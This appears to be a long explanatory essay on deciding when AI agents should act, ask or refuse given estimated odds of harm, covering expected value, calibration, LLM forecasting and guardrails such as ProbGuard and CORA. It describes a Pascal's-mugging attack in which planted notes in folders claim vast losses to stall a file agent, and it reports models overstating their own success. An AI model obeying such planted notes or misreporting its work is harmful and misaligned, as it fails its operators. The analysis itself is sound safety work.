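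Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions with outcomes for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and under 70% of those labeled high risk. The scores put students in roughly the right order but understated their chances of graduating. They understated them more for White students, so a school that ranked everyone from highest to lowest predicted risk would have put White students ahead of non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

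The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just above and below the high-risk cutoff. These students were almost alike, but only some received the label. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so it may have had no effect or a worthwhile one.

The study doesn't show whether better use of the scores would have helped more. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no firm instructions on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. The scores also estimated each student's risk, but a school choosing whom to help needs to know how much the help would lower that risk. Suppose tutoring would cut one student's risk of dropping out from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%. If the school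 can tutor only one of them and chooses by risk, it will pick the first, whose risk would fall by 2 percentage points, over the second, whose risk would fall by 10.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the individual scores were unnecessary. Dropouts are concentrated in certain places, and five schools account for 10% of the state's total. They calculate that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation at least as much. Their argument depends on help working equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If it works much better for some students, a school would gain from knowing which ones, but it couldn't necessarily identify them from a dropout score. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin.

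### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly against systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and examined eight closely, including tools for setting bail, hiring and investigating families. They list seven flaws that they believe engineering cannot easily fix. One is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. For example, a court may set higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, and the higher bail may itself make reoffending more likely.

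Other flaws concern the prediction itself. A health program meant to find the sickest patients may predict their medical costs instead, which are low for people who have trouble getting care. A tool may also be used in conditions unlike those in its training data. In some places that used one pretrial risk tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detained too many people. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers have to show how theirs avoid the flaws. In the 2024 journal version, they say these problems make predictive optimization "fail on its own terms".

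The Wisconsin results support this argument in part, because they show how little an accurate prediction may achieve. But they also show that a system can predict an important social outcome fairly well, which Wang and colleagues doubt. Zezulka and Genin's proposal answers the objection about decisions more directly, because a court that knew the odds of reoffending under each level of bail could take the effect of bail into account. Zezulka and Genin found a case in Swiss data where such estimates would help. The unemployed people at highest risk had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain the most from it. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall.

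Estimating the probability of harm for each action does not remove the other flaws. These estimates are also harder to get, since nobody observes what the same defendant would have done under a different bail decision. But the flaws alone do not show that decision-makers should abandon prediction. Judges and caseworkers also misjudge people, so a fair evaluation has to use their error rate as a baseline.

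The file agent avoids some of these difficulties, because a folder does not react to its score and the company can test deletions on copies. It also estimates the odds that a particular action will cause harm, whereas Wisconsin's schools received a risk score and had to decide what to do about it.

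## Turning odds into a choice by expected value

The usual way to turn an estimate of the odds of harm into a decision is to choose the option with the highest expected value. For the file agent, deleting a folder is worth $200 − $50,000 × *p*, where *p* is the odds of permanent loss, given whatever the agent does next. Refusing is worth $0 if the folder does no harm where it is. The two options are equal when *p* is 200 / 50,000, or 0.4%, so the agent should delete the folder if *p* is lower and refuse if it is higher.

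The threshold is the benefit divided by the loss, so it changes with both. For a database worth $500,000, it would be 0.04%. A guardrail that blocks only deletions with a risk above a fixed 1% would allow some that lose the company money on average.

### The option of asking

Suppose the agent can also ask an employee, who spends $20 worth of time on the question and recognises every folder whose deletion would cause a loss. The company gets its $200 if deleting the folder is harmless, and nothing otherwise, because the employee says no. Asking is therefore worth $200 × (1 − *p*) − $20, or $180 − $200 × *p*.

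| Odds of loss | Delete | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $195 | $179.98 | $0 |
| 0.2% | $100 | $179.60 | $0 |
| 1% | −$300 | $178 | $0 |
| 50% | −$24,800 | $80 | $0 |
| 95% | −$47,300 | −$10 | $0 |

Deleting beats asking only when *p* is below 20 / 49,800, or about 0.04%. Asking beats refusing until *p* reaches 90%. The harm is the same as before, but the agent should now stop deleting on its own at a tenth of the previous odds. It should ask the employee about the folder with odds of 0.2%, which was worth deleting when the only alternative was to refuse.

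Doctors face the same three-way choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating at once. *CATWAY* (2026) calculates two such thresholds for robots that follow instructions, based on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) compares acting with asking for AI agents that listen and respond to speech. Its formula implies that an agent should act only if its chance of being wrong is below the cost of asking divided by the sum of the gain from a right action and the loss from a wrong one. With the file company's numbers, that limit is 20 / 50,000, or 0.04% again.

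That formula assumes the employee always answers correctly. If the employee misses one harmful folder in ten, asking is worth $180 − $5,180 × *p*. The lower threshold barely moves, from 0.040% to 0.045%, but the upper one drops from 90% to 3.5%. Asking an employee who is usually right is still worthwhile when a folder is very likely safe, but not when it probably holds a needed database, because a 10% chance of a wrong answer is then too expensive.

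Whether to ask a person before acting also depends on the loss from asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either carry out the repair it thinks is right or ask a person first. A repair counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a wrong repair adds 10 more. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If asking counts as a loss of 1 unit, the robot should ask unless its own diagnosis is right at least 82% of the time. That threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

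The cost of asking a question can also vary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes the cost of waiting for a busy person. In its model, an agent first searches for the answer itself and asks after a certain number of failed searches. If sending a question costs little, the agent asks immediately and keeps searching while it waits. If a backlog at the file company raised the full cost of a question from $20 to $100, the agent should delete folders without asking as long as the odds of harm are no higher than 0.2%.

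### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used the two-option version of this calculation for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather ensemble, cites work on it from 1952. A user can pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if it comes. Protecting is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is higher than the cost-loss ratio, *C* / *L*. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, where users whose ratio is below 10% should protect themselves. For the file agent, protecting means refusing the task and losing the $200 benefit, so the company's ratio is 0.4%.

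A forecast can be valuable to some users and useless to others because their ratios differ. Researchers measure this with relative economic value, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than always making the same choice based on how often the event usually happens. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) calculated it for an AI system's forecasts of conditions in the highest or lowest tenth for each location. For warm extremes one day ahead, a single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. A single forecast gives everyone the same yes or no, but an ensemble gives a probability, so cautious users can act at 5% and others can wait until 60%.

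The file company's ratio of 0.004 is outside even the ensemble's range, so someone with that ratio should protect against an event that happens one day in ten whatever the forecast is. The forecasts were worth most to users whose ratio equalled the event's usual frequency, because without a forecast those users had no reason to prefer protecting over not protecting, or the reverse.

All these rules assume that the probability is accurate. If the agent estimates a 0.2% chance of loss for folders whose deletion actually causes losses 0.6% of the time, it will delete many that it should leave alone.

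### When a better estimate is worth buying

Before deciding, the agent could pay for more information. *Value of Information* (2026), on when AI agents should question their users, defines what that is worth:

value of information = average value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

The agent should ask a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

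Suppose the agent can only delete or refuse, and puts the odds of loss at 0.2%, so deleting is worth $100. It could first scan the server's logs to see whether any program has opened the folder lately. In 95% of cases the scan finds nothing, the odds fall to 0.05%, and the agent deletes the folder, a choice now worth $175. In the other 5% the scan finds activity, the odds rise to 3.05%, and the agent refuses and gets nothing. The average is 95% of $175, or $166.25. That is $66.25 more than deleting right away, so the scan is worth up to $66.25.

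A scan that moved the odds to either 0.1% or 0.3% would be worth nothing, because the agent would delete the folder in both cases. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a similar condition, under which an answer has no positive value if it does not change what the agent believes, what it may do, or what its later actions are worth.

No information about this folder can be worth more than certainty. An agent that knew for sure whether the deletion would cause a loss would earn $200 in 99.8% of cases and nothing in the rest. That averages $199.60, which is $99.60 more than it would expect without certainty, so the perfect employee, who provides certainty for $20, is well worth paying. If the odds of a loss were 0.01%, certainty would be worth only about $5. Its value peaks at $199.20, when the odds are at the 0.4% threshold.

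The scan's value also depends on the available options. If the agent can consult the employee at a cost of $20, it should do so whether the odds are 0.05% or 3.05%. The scan, which was worth $66.25 without this option, is then worth nothing because it can't change the decision.

### Many small risks

A threshold applied to one action at a time can give a false sense of safety. Suppose the agent deletes 1,000 folders, and each deletion has an independent 0.4% chance of losing a database. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.996 to the power of 1,000, or about 1.8%, so the company has about a 98% chance of losing at least one database.

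That isn't necessarily a reason to be stricter. At 0.4%, the company expects four losses, which cost $200,000 and cancel out the $200,000 it saves. At 0.2%, it still has an 86% chance of at least one loss, but it expects only two and comes out $100,000 ahead on average. It ends up behind only if it has five or more losses, and the chance of that is about 5%. Over 10,000 clean-ups at the same odds, the chance of ending up behind is less than 1 in 10,000. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) notes that maximising expected value is the best long-run policy for choices repeated many times. The company can accept an occasional loss when losses simply add up and it can pay for them.

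The calculation changes if a single loss can put a company out of business. Suppose a company worth $2 million would have to close if it lost one database. If the loss is counted as $50,000, a clean-up that saves $200 and has a 0.2% chance of destroying the database looks like a $100 gain. But after 1,000 such clean-ups, the company has an 86% chance of having closed. The loss should be counted as $2 million, which lowers the threshold to 200 / 2,000,000, or 0.01%. Even at that level, 1,000 clean-ups would carry a 9.5% chance of closure.

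Some designs also limit the chance of a large loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate for agents that rely on stored information. The gate allows an action only if the expected loss is no more than the loss from abstaining, and if both the expected loss and the chance of a large loss are within set limits. These limits apply to each action separately, so a company that will accept a 1% chance of ruin over 1,000 actions would have to set the limit on the chance of a large loss at about 0.001% per action.

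Shared causes are harder to deal with, because the odds for each action don't show them. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that the agent has misunderstood how the company labels its databases. If it has, each of the 1,000 deletions destroys a database, and if it hasn't, none does. Each deletion still has a 0.2% chance of destroying a database, and the expected number of losses is still two. The chance of any loss has fallen from 86% to 0.2%, but a loss would now mean losing all 1,000 databases at once, at $50 million. Deleting a few folders first and waiting to see whether anything breaks would help here, though it would have been of little use when the risks were independent.

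Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models what share of an agent's actions people should review. If one error doesn't lead to others and all actions look alike, it is best to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors spread through other unreviewed actions, reviewing only some of them can be best. In one example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and reviewing about a fifth of actions gives the lowest total cost. The best share depends on how fast errors spread, which a company would have to measure.

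### The axioms behind expected utility

The long-run argument doesn't cover a choice that someone makes only once. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that doesn't rely on repetition. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
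- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other split.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

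The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The best outcome, a successful clean-up, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a lost database, gets 0. The company then finds the odds of loss at which it is indifferent between deleting a folder and leaving it alone. If those odds are 0.4%, leaving the folder alone has a utility of 0.996, and the company is valuing every dollar equally. A more cautious company might choose 0.1%, which makes the utility 0.999. Its threshold is four times as strict, but it also maximises expected utility. The theorem doesn't determine how much a company should fear a loss, but it does require all the company's choices to reflect the same degree of fear.

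Gustafsson (2022) argues that a rational agent has to accept the axioms. He defends each one with a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves anyone who violates the axiom worse off for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small fee to swap B for A, ending up with what it started with but less money.

Completeness is the axiom people give up most readily. A company may have no idea how many lost databases are as bad as one leaked medical record, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality doesn't require it to have an opinion. Most decision theorists ask only that someone could fill the gaps in their preferences without creating a contradiction. People who think an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes dispute the independence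 axiom. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists their objection among four major challenges to expected utility, along with goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities, and infinite or unbounded value.

### Pascal's mugging

If value is unbounded, a large enough loss can outweigh any probability, however small. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out if he is refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a few symbols can name a gigantic number, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky presented this as a problem for AI because a program that multiplies probabilities by utilities would pay the stranger, while people dismiss the threat.

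*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a version with a promise instead of a threat. A mugger asks Pascal for a wallet worth one happy day and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected return is 100 days. That is more than the one day he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

An attacker could use the same trick to stop the file agent from working. In a note placed in every folder on the server, the attacker could claim that deleting the folder will set off a disaster that costs the world $1 quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). If the agent gives this a chance of one in a trillion, the expected loss is $1 million, so the agent will give up $200 to avoid deleting the folder.

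Keeping the folder could also cause a disaster, but Yudkowsky argues that the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly. With stakes that large, even the slightest difference between their probabilities would determine the choice.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

One reply is to put a lower limit on utility, so that no outcome counts as worse than a certain amount. If the agent treats every disaster above $1 billion as a $1 billion disaster, the note's expected cost is a tenth of a cent and the agent deletes the folder. Kosonen points out in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that standard axiom systems for expected utility typically require utilities to have limits anyway.

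A drawback is that the agent ignores how far a disaster goes beyond the floor. It would choose a 99% chance of a $100 billion disaster over a certain $1 billion one. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe this as extreme risk seeking about very bad outcomes. They find it especially implausible, since an additional year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. They also object that limits on value make choices depend on distant events. If enough had already gone wrong in another galaxy, the world would be close to the floor and a new disaster here would hardly count. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes a related problem with limits on positive value, which is that extra happy lives can't keep adding the same value as their number grows.

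Kosonen notes that a floor set very far out can still produce verdicts that look fanatical. With a floor of $1 quadrillion, the note would have an expected cost of $1,000, and the agent would obey it again.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. With a cutoff of one in a million, the agent ignores the note but still gives full weight to large disasters with probabilities above the cutoff.

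But the result can depend on how finely the agent divides a risk into separate outcomes. Suppose a deletion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying all the company's data, which is above the cutoff. If the failure could start on any of 100 disks and the agent treats each starting point as a separate outcome, each has a 1 in 10 million chance. That is below the cutoff, so the agent ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider a fix that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of results. The agent would then consider the total chance of an outcome at least this bad, which counts all 100 disks together.

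The repaired rule still gives strange results near the cutoff. An agent following it would choose a 0.9 in a million chance of a catastrophe over a 1.1 in a million chance of losing one database. Below the cutoff, agents become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) makes this point about rules that exclude unlikely states. The file agent, for example, would not spend a cent to make a risk below the cutoff a thousand times smaller.

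Small risks that the agent ignores one by one can also add up. If each deletion has a 1 in 2 million chance of destroying everything, an agent with a cutoff of 1 in a million will ignore the risk every time. After a million deletions, the chance that at least one has destroyed everything is 39%. The company could apply the cutoff to the agent's whole working life instead, but someone would then have to decide which actions, and which other agents, count toward the same total.

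### Why every reply has a price

Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule for choosing between gambles has some unwelcome consequence. In their example, you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

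Beckstead and Thomas call someone who takes every trade "reckless", and that person will also pay the mugger. Someone who stops at any point is "timid", turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Both the floor and the cutoff are timid in this sense. The only other option is to give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. The same choice arises for losses. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) defines fanaticism as including the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

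Recklessness has another problem besides the mugger. A gamble could offer a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. You would therefore trade any prize you won for another play.

For an agent that acts millions of times, ignoring all odds below a cutoff seems more dangerous than setting a floor on how bad an outcome can count. Real disasters may have tiny odds per action, and an agent with a cutoff would ignore them all. An agent with a floor still counts those odds. It makes its worst mistakes when choosing between disasters that are both beyond the floor, but an agent that clears old files should hand those choices to a person anyway.

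## Checking that stated probabilities of harm are right

Choosing by expected value relies on accurate probabilities, but a single outcome can't show whether a probability is accurate. If the file agent estimates a 0.2% chance of loss and the true chance is 0.6%, nearly every deletion is still harmless, so the company has to compare many estimates with many outcomes.

### Calibration and discrimination

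A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of what happens:

P(*H* given that the forecast is *x*) = *x*, for every *x* the predictor uses

If the agent gives each of 10,000 deletions a 0.2% chance of causing a loss and 20 of them do, the estimates are calibrated. If 60 do, the agent understates the risk by a factor of three.

Discrimination is the ability to give harmful cases higher scores than harmless ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Halving every estimate ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

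A predictor can give accurate probabilities without ranking cases well, and vice versa. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures with its results. The stated chances averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. Although the estimates were very poor as probabilities, their AUROC was 0.714 (0.5 is chance), which made them a useful guide to which conjectures to try first.

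The opposite problem, a calibrated predictor that can't tell safer actions from riskier ones, is easier to overlook. Suppose half the deletions the file agent proposes have a 0.05% chance of loss and the other half 0.55%. A predictor that can't tell them apart gives all of them 0.3%, which is the correct average, so it is perfectly calibrated. Since 0.3% is below the company's 0.4% threshold, the agent carries out every deletion and earns an average of $50 on each. With a predictor that tells them apart, the agent would carry out only the safer half and earn an average of $175 on each, or $87.50 per proposed deletion.

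### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let *x* be the forecast, and let *y* be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two rules are in common use, and lower scores are better in both:

Brier score = (*x* − *y*)²

logarithmic score = −ln(*x*) if the harm happens, and −ln(1 − *x*) if it doesn't

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability it believes. The Brier score is the squared penalty used earlier to train the outcome predictor, where the best answer was the true frequency *p*. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for stating a probability *x* is −*p* ln(*x*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*). Its slope is −*p*/*x* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which is zero only when *x* equals *p*.

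Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. If the company scored forecasts by the absolute difference between *x* and *y*, the expected penalty would be *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*x*. When a deletion is less likely than not to cause harm, this penalty grows with *x*, so a predictor trained to minimize it would state a zero probability of harm.

The two proper rules treat rare harms differently. If a loss follows a forecast of 0.2%, the Brier score is 0.996 and the logarithmic score is 6.2. If the forecast was 0.001%, the scores are 0.99998 and 11.5. The Brier score hardly changes, although the second forecast was 200 times lower. The same thing happens when we score the two predictors from the last example:

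| Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Earnings per proposed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% for every deletion | 0.002991 | 0.02042 | $50 |
| 0.05% or 0.55%, correctly assigned | 0.002985 | 0.01920 | $87.50 |

The second predictor earns the company 75% more, but its logarithmic score is only 6% better and its Brier score 0.2% better.

Another popular measure, the expected calibration error, can miss the difference. It sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each bin. Every forecast in this example falls in the bin from 0% to 10%. If a predictor swapped its forecasts for the two kinds of deletion, its mean forecast would still be 0.3%, so its calibration error would still be zero. Yet the agent would carry out only the riskier half and lose $37.50 per proposal.

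### Errors that change a choice

The size of an error is a poor guide to its cost. Suppose the predictor gives 2% to folders with a true rate of 10%. The agent correctly refuses to delete them, so the error costs nothing. If the predictor gives 0.3% to folders with a true rate of 0.5%, the error is 40 times smaller, but the agent deletes them and loses an average of $50 each time.

A company with one threshold therefore needs only two comparisons. The average forecast should match the share of deletions that cause a loss, both among those the agent would carry out and among those it would refuse. The forecasts in the first group are all below 0.4%, so their average is too. If that average is correct, carrying out all those deletions is better than refusing them all. By the same reasoning, refusing the whole second group is better than carrying it out. The company can also predict its average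 loss.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, developed this idea under the name decision calibration. (This is a different Zhao from the one who tested predictive guardrails.) Take a set of loss functions ℓ, which give the cost of each action under each outcome, and a set of decision rules δ, which turn a forecast into an action. A predictor is decision calibrated if, for every matching pair,

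average of ℓ(simulated outcome, δ(forecast)) = average of ℓ(actual outcome, δ(forecast))

The simulated outcomes are random draws from the forecast's own probabilities. If average losses are the same under simulated and real outcomes, users who trust the forecasts will, on average, lose as much as they expect. They also can't do better by following a rule designed for another loss function in the set.

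This is most useful when one predictor serves many people and there are many possible outcomes. The paper's example is a service that estimates which of seven skin conditions a patient has, for hospitals with different treatments and costs. To satisfy every user, the service would have to be calibrated for each list of seven probabilities. Even with probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 8,008 lists, and checking each one would require enough patients who received it. But a hospital choosing among three treatments only needs to sort the lists into three groups, one for each treatment. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to check all such groupings grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes, whereas full calibration can need exponentially many.

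Their repair method finds the grouping with the largest gaps between forecasts and outcomes, shifts the forecasts in each group to close that group's gap, and repeats until no large gap is left. They tested it on a skin-image classifier with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions. About five rounds brought expected losses much closer to actual ones and slightly improved the decisions. On photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the gains were smaller and the method was more likely to overfit.

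Finding the worst grouping can be hard for a computer even when there is enough data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two actions. It proposes alternatives that require good calibration on yes-or-no questions about the outcome.

Decision calibration only guarantees accuracy on average, so a predictor can satisfy it without distinguishing riskier cases from safer ones. The predictor that gives every deletion 0.3% satisfies it because the company expects $50 per deletion and gets that on average. Multicalibration is a stronger condition that requires calibration within every group that a reasonable amount of computation could identify from the inputs. If the riskier folders have a different owner, for example, a multicalibrated predictor can't give both kinds of folder 0.3%.

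### How well language models forecast events

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Earlier in 2026, the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress for language models, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July there was no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the top systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. These systems add other tools and steps to language models. Cassi's, for instance, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

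The comparison is weakened because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and on different questions. The institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that predictions from 2024 are no substitute for competing against superforecasters now.

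ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse on these questions than the price they were given. None clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a more direct comparison because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In its summer 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Because the scoring is logarithmic, this gap means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 0.3% less probability, in relative terms, than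 the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or about 18% less probability.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four leading models' forecasts of all 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration.

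A guardrail also needs conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely a harm is if the agent takes a particular action. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder to check, because nobody observes what would have followed from the other choice. The institute is therefore testing forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

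### How well models judge their own work

Language models are much worse at estimating their own chances of success, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether to act or ask for help. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks from two benchmarks before starting, and all of them were overconfident on both. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points.

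Agents are still overconfident after the task is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged completed work, and a Gemini model predicted a success rate of 77% when the actual rate was 22%. Telling the agents to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, but the estimates were still too high.

Poor calibration may come partly from training. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that the later training that makes them useful assistants can make their calibration worse.

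Developers can often correct a model's stated probabilities without retraining it. They collect past estimates and their outcomes, then fit a curve that converts each estimate into a corrected probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits steps that never go down. If 60% estimates have come true 10% of the time, the curve turns 60% into 10%. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* uses such curves in its gate for agents that rely on stored information. The gate combines the model's confidence with other evidence, including how recent the information is and where it came from, and recalibrates the combined estimate on separate data. Such a curve corrects the probabilities but can't distinguish between cases that have the same original score.

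### ProbGuard

A guardrail can also learn probabilities from simulated futures. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) describes one that estimates how likely a language model's half-written reply is to turn out unsafe. The same opening words can lead to a refusal or to dangerous instructions, so a yes-or-no label doesn't fit an unfinished reply.

To create the training data, the researchers stop a model after its first 5 to 15 tokens and have it complete the reply 16 times. A second model, CalibEval, judges each completion as safe or unsafe, and the unsafe share becomes the target. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 25%.

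ProbGuard then learns to predict that share from the user's prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities. It trains on the logarithmic score, with the share in place of a yes-or-no outcome. The share comes from the same rollout counting that produced the odds of harm earlier, but all the simulation happens during training. In use, the guardrail makes a single prediction, and the largest version takes about 36 seconds for 1,000 replies.

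The researchers tested ProbGuard on replies from three language models to prompts from three datasets. It had the best Brier score in all nine combinations and the best expected calibration error in eight. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, its Brier score was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the strongest competing method and 0.152 for a method that asks a model to state its confidence. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, six kinds of attack got an unsafe reply 54% of the time on one set of harmful requests and 38% on another. When ProbGuard checked the first ten tokens, both rates fell below 1%.

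The calibration results are less informative about real harm. Huang and colleagues scored the predictions against additional sampled completions judged by CalibEval, so the scores don't reflect CalibEval's mistakes. On one dataset, CalibEval wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe replies as unsafe. At that rate, a reply with no chance of turning out unsafe would get an average target of about 6%. That may not matter for a chatbot that stops replies at 50%, but it is about 15 times the file company's threshold.

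Sampling adds further noise. With 16 completions, the smallest target above zero is 6.25%, and a reply with a true risk of 1% gets a target of zero 85% of the time. Averaging over many similar replies can still teach the model the right risk, but more samples would not remove the judge's errors. Targets from 16 completions led to a different verdict than targets from 128 in 3.6% of cases.

### CORA

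Another approach accepts that the scores are not probabilities and looks for a threshold that works anyway. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Their method is called conformal risk control. The user chooses a harm budget α, such as 1%, and the method sets the threshold as follows:

1. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1.
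2. The developers collect *n* actions that the Guardian did not train on and label each as harmful or harmless.
3. For any threshold, they count the harmful actions with scores at or below it. These are the ones the gate would wrongly let through.
4. They choose the highest threshold for which (count + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than α.

With 999 labelled actions and a 1% budget, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions. The developers therefore set it as high as they can without exceeding that number.

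The formula adds 1 for the next action, whose outcome is unknown, as if it were harmful and let through. The threshold is therefore at least as strict as one set with that action's label known, under which harmful actions let through would make up at most a fraction α of all *n* + 1 actions. If the actions are exchangeable, meaning they could equally well have come in any order, the next one is no more likely than the others to be harmful and let through, so the chance of this is at most α. The proof doesn't depend on the Guardian's accuracy, but with a poor Guardian the gate will have to block many harmless actions.

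The budget is a share of all proposed actions, including those the gate blocks. If a gate with a 1% budget blocks half of all actions, up to 2% of those it lets through could be harmful. A small budget also requires a lot of data. With fewer than 999 labelled actions, no threshold can satisfy a budget of 0.1%, even one that lets none of the harmful actions through.

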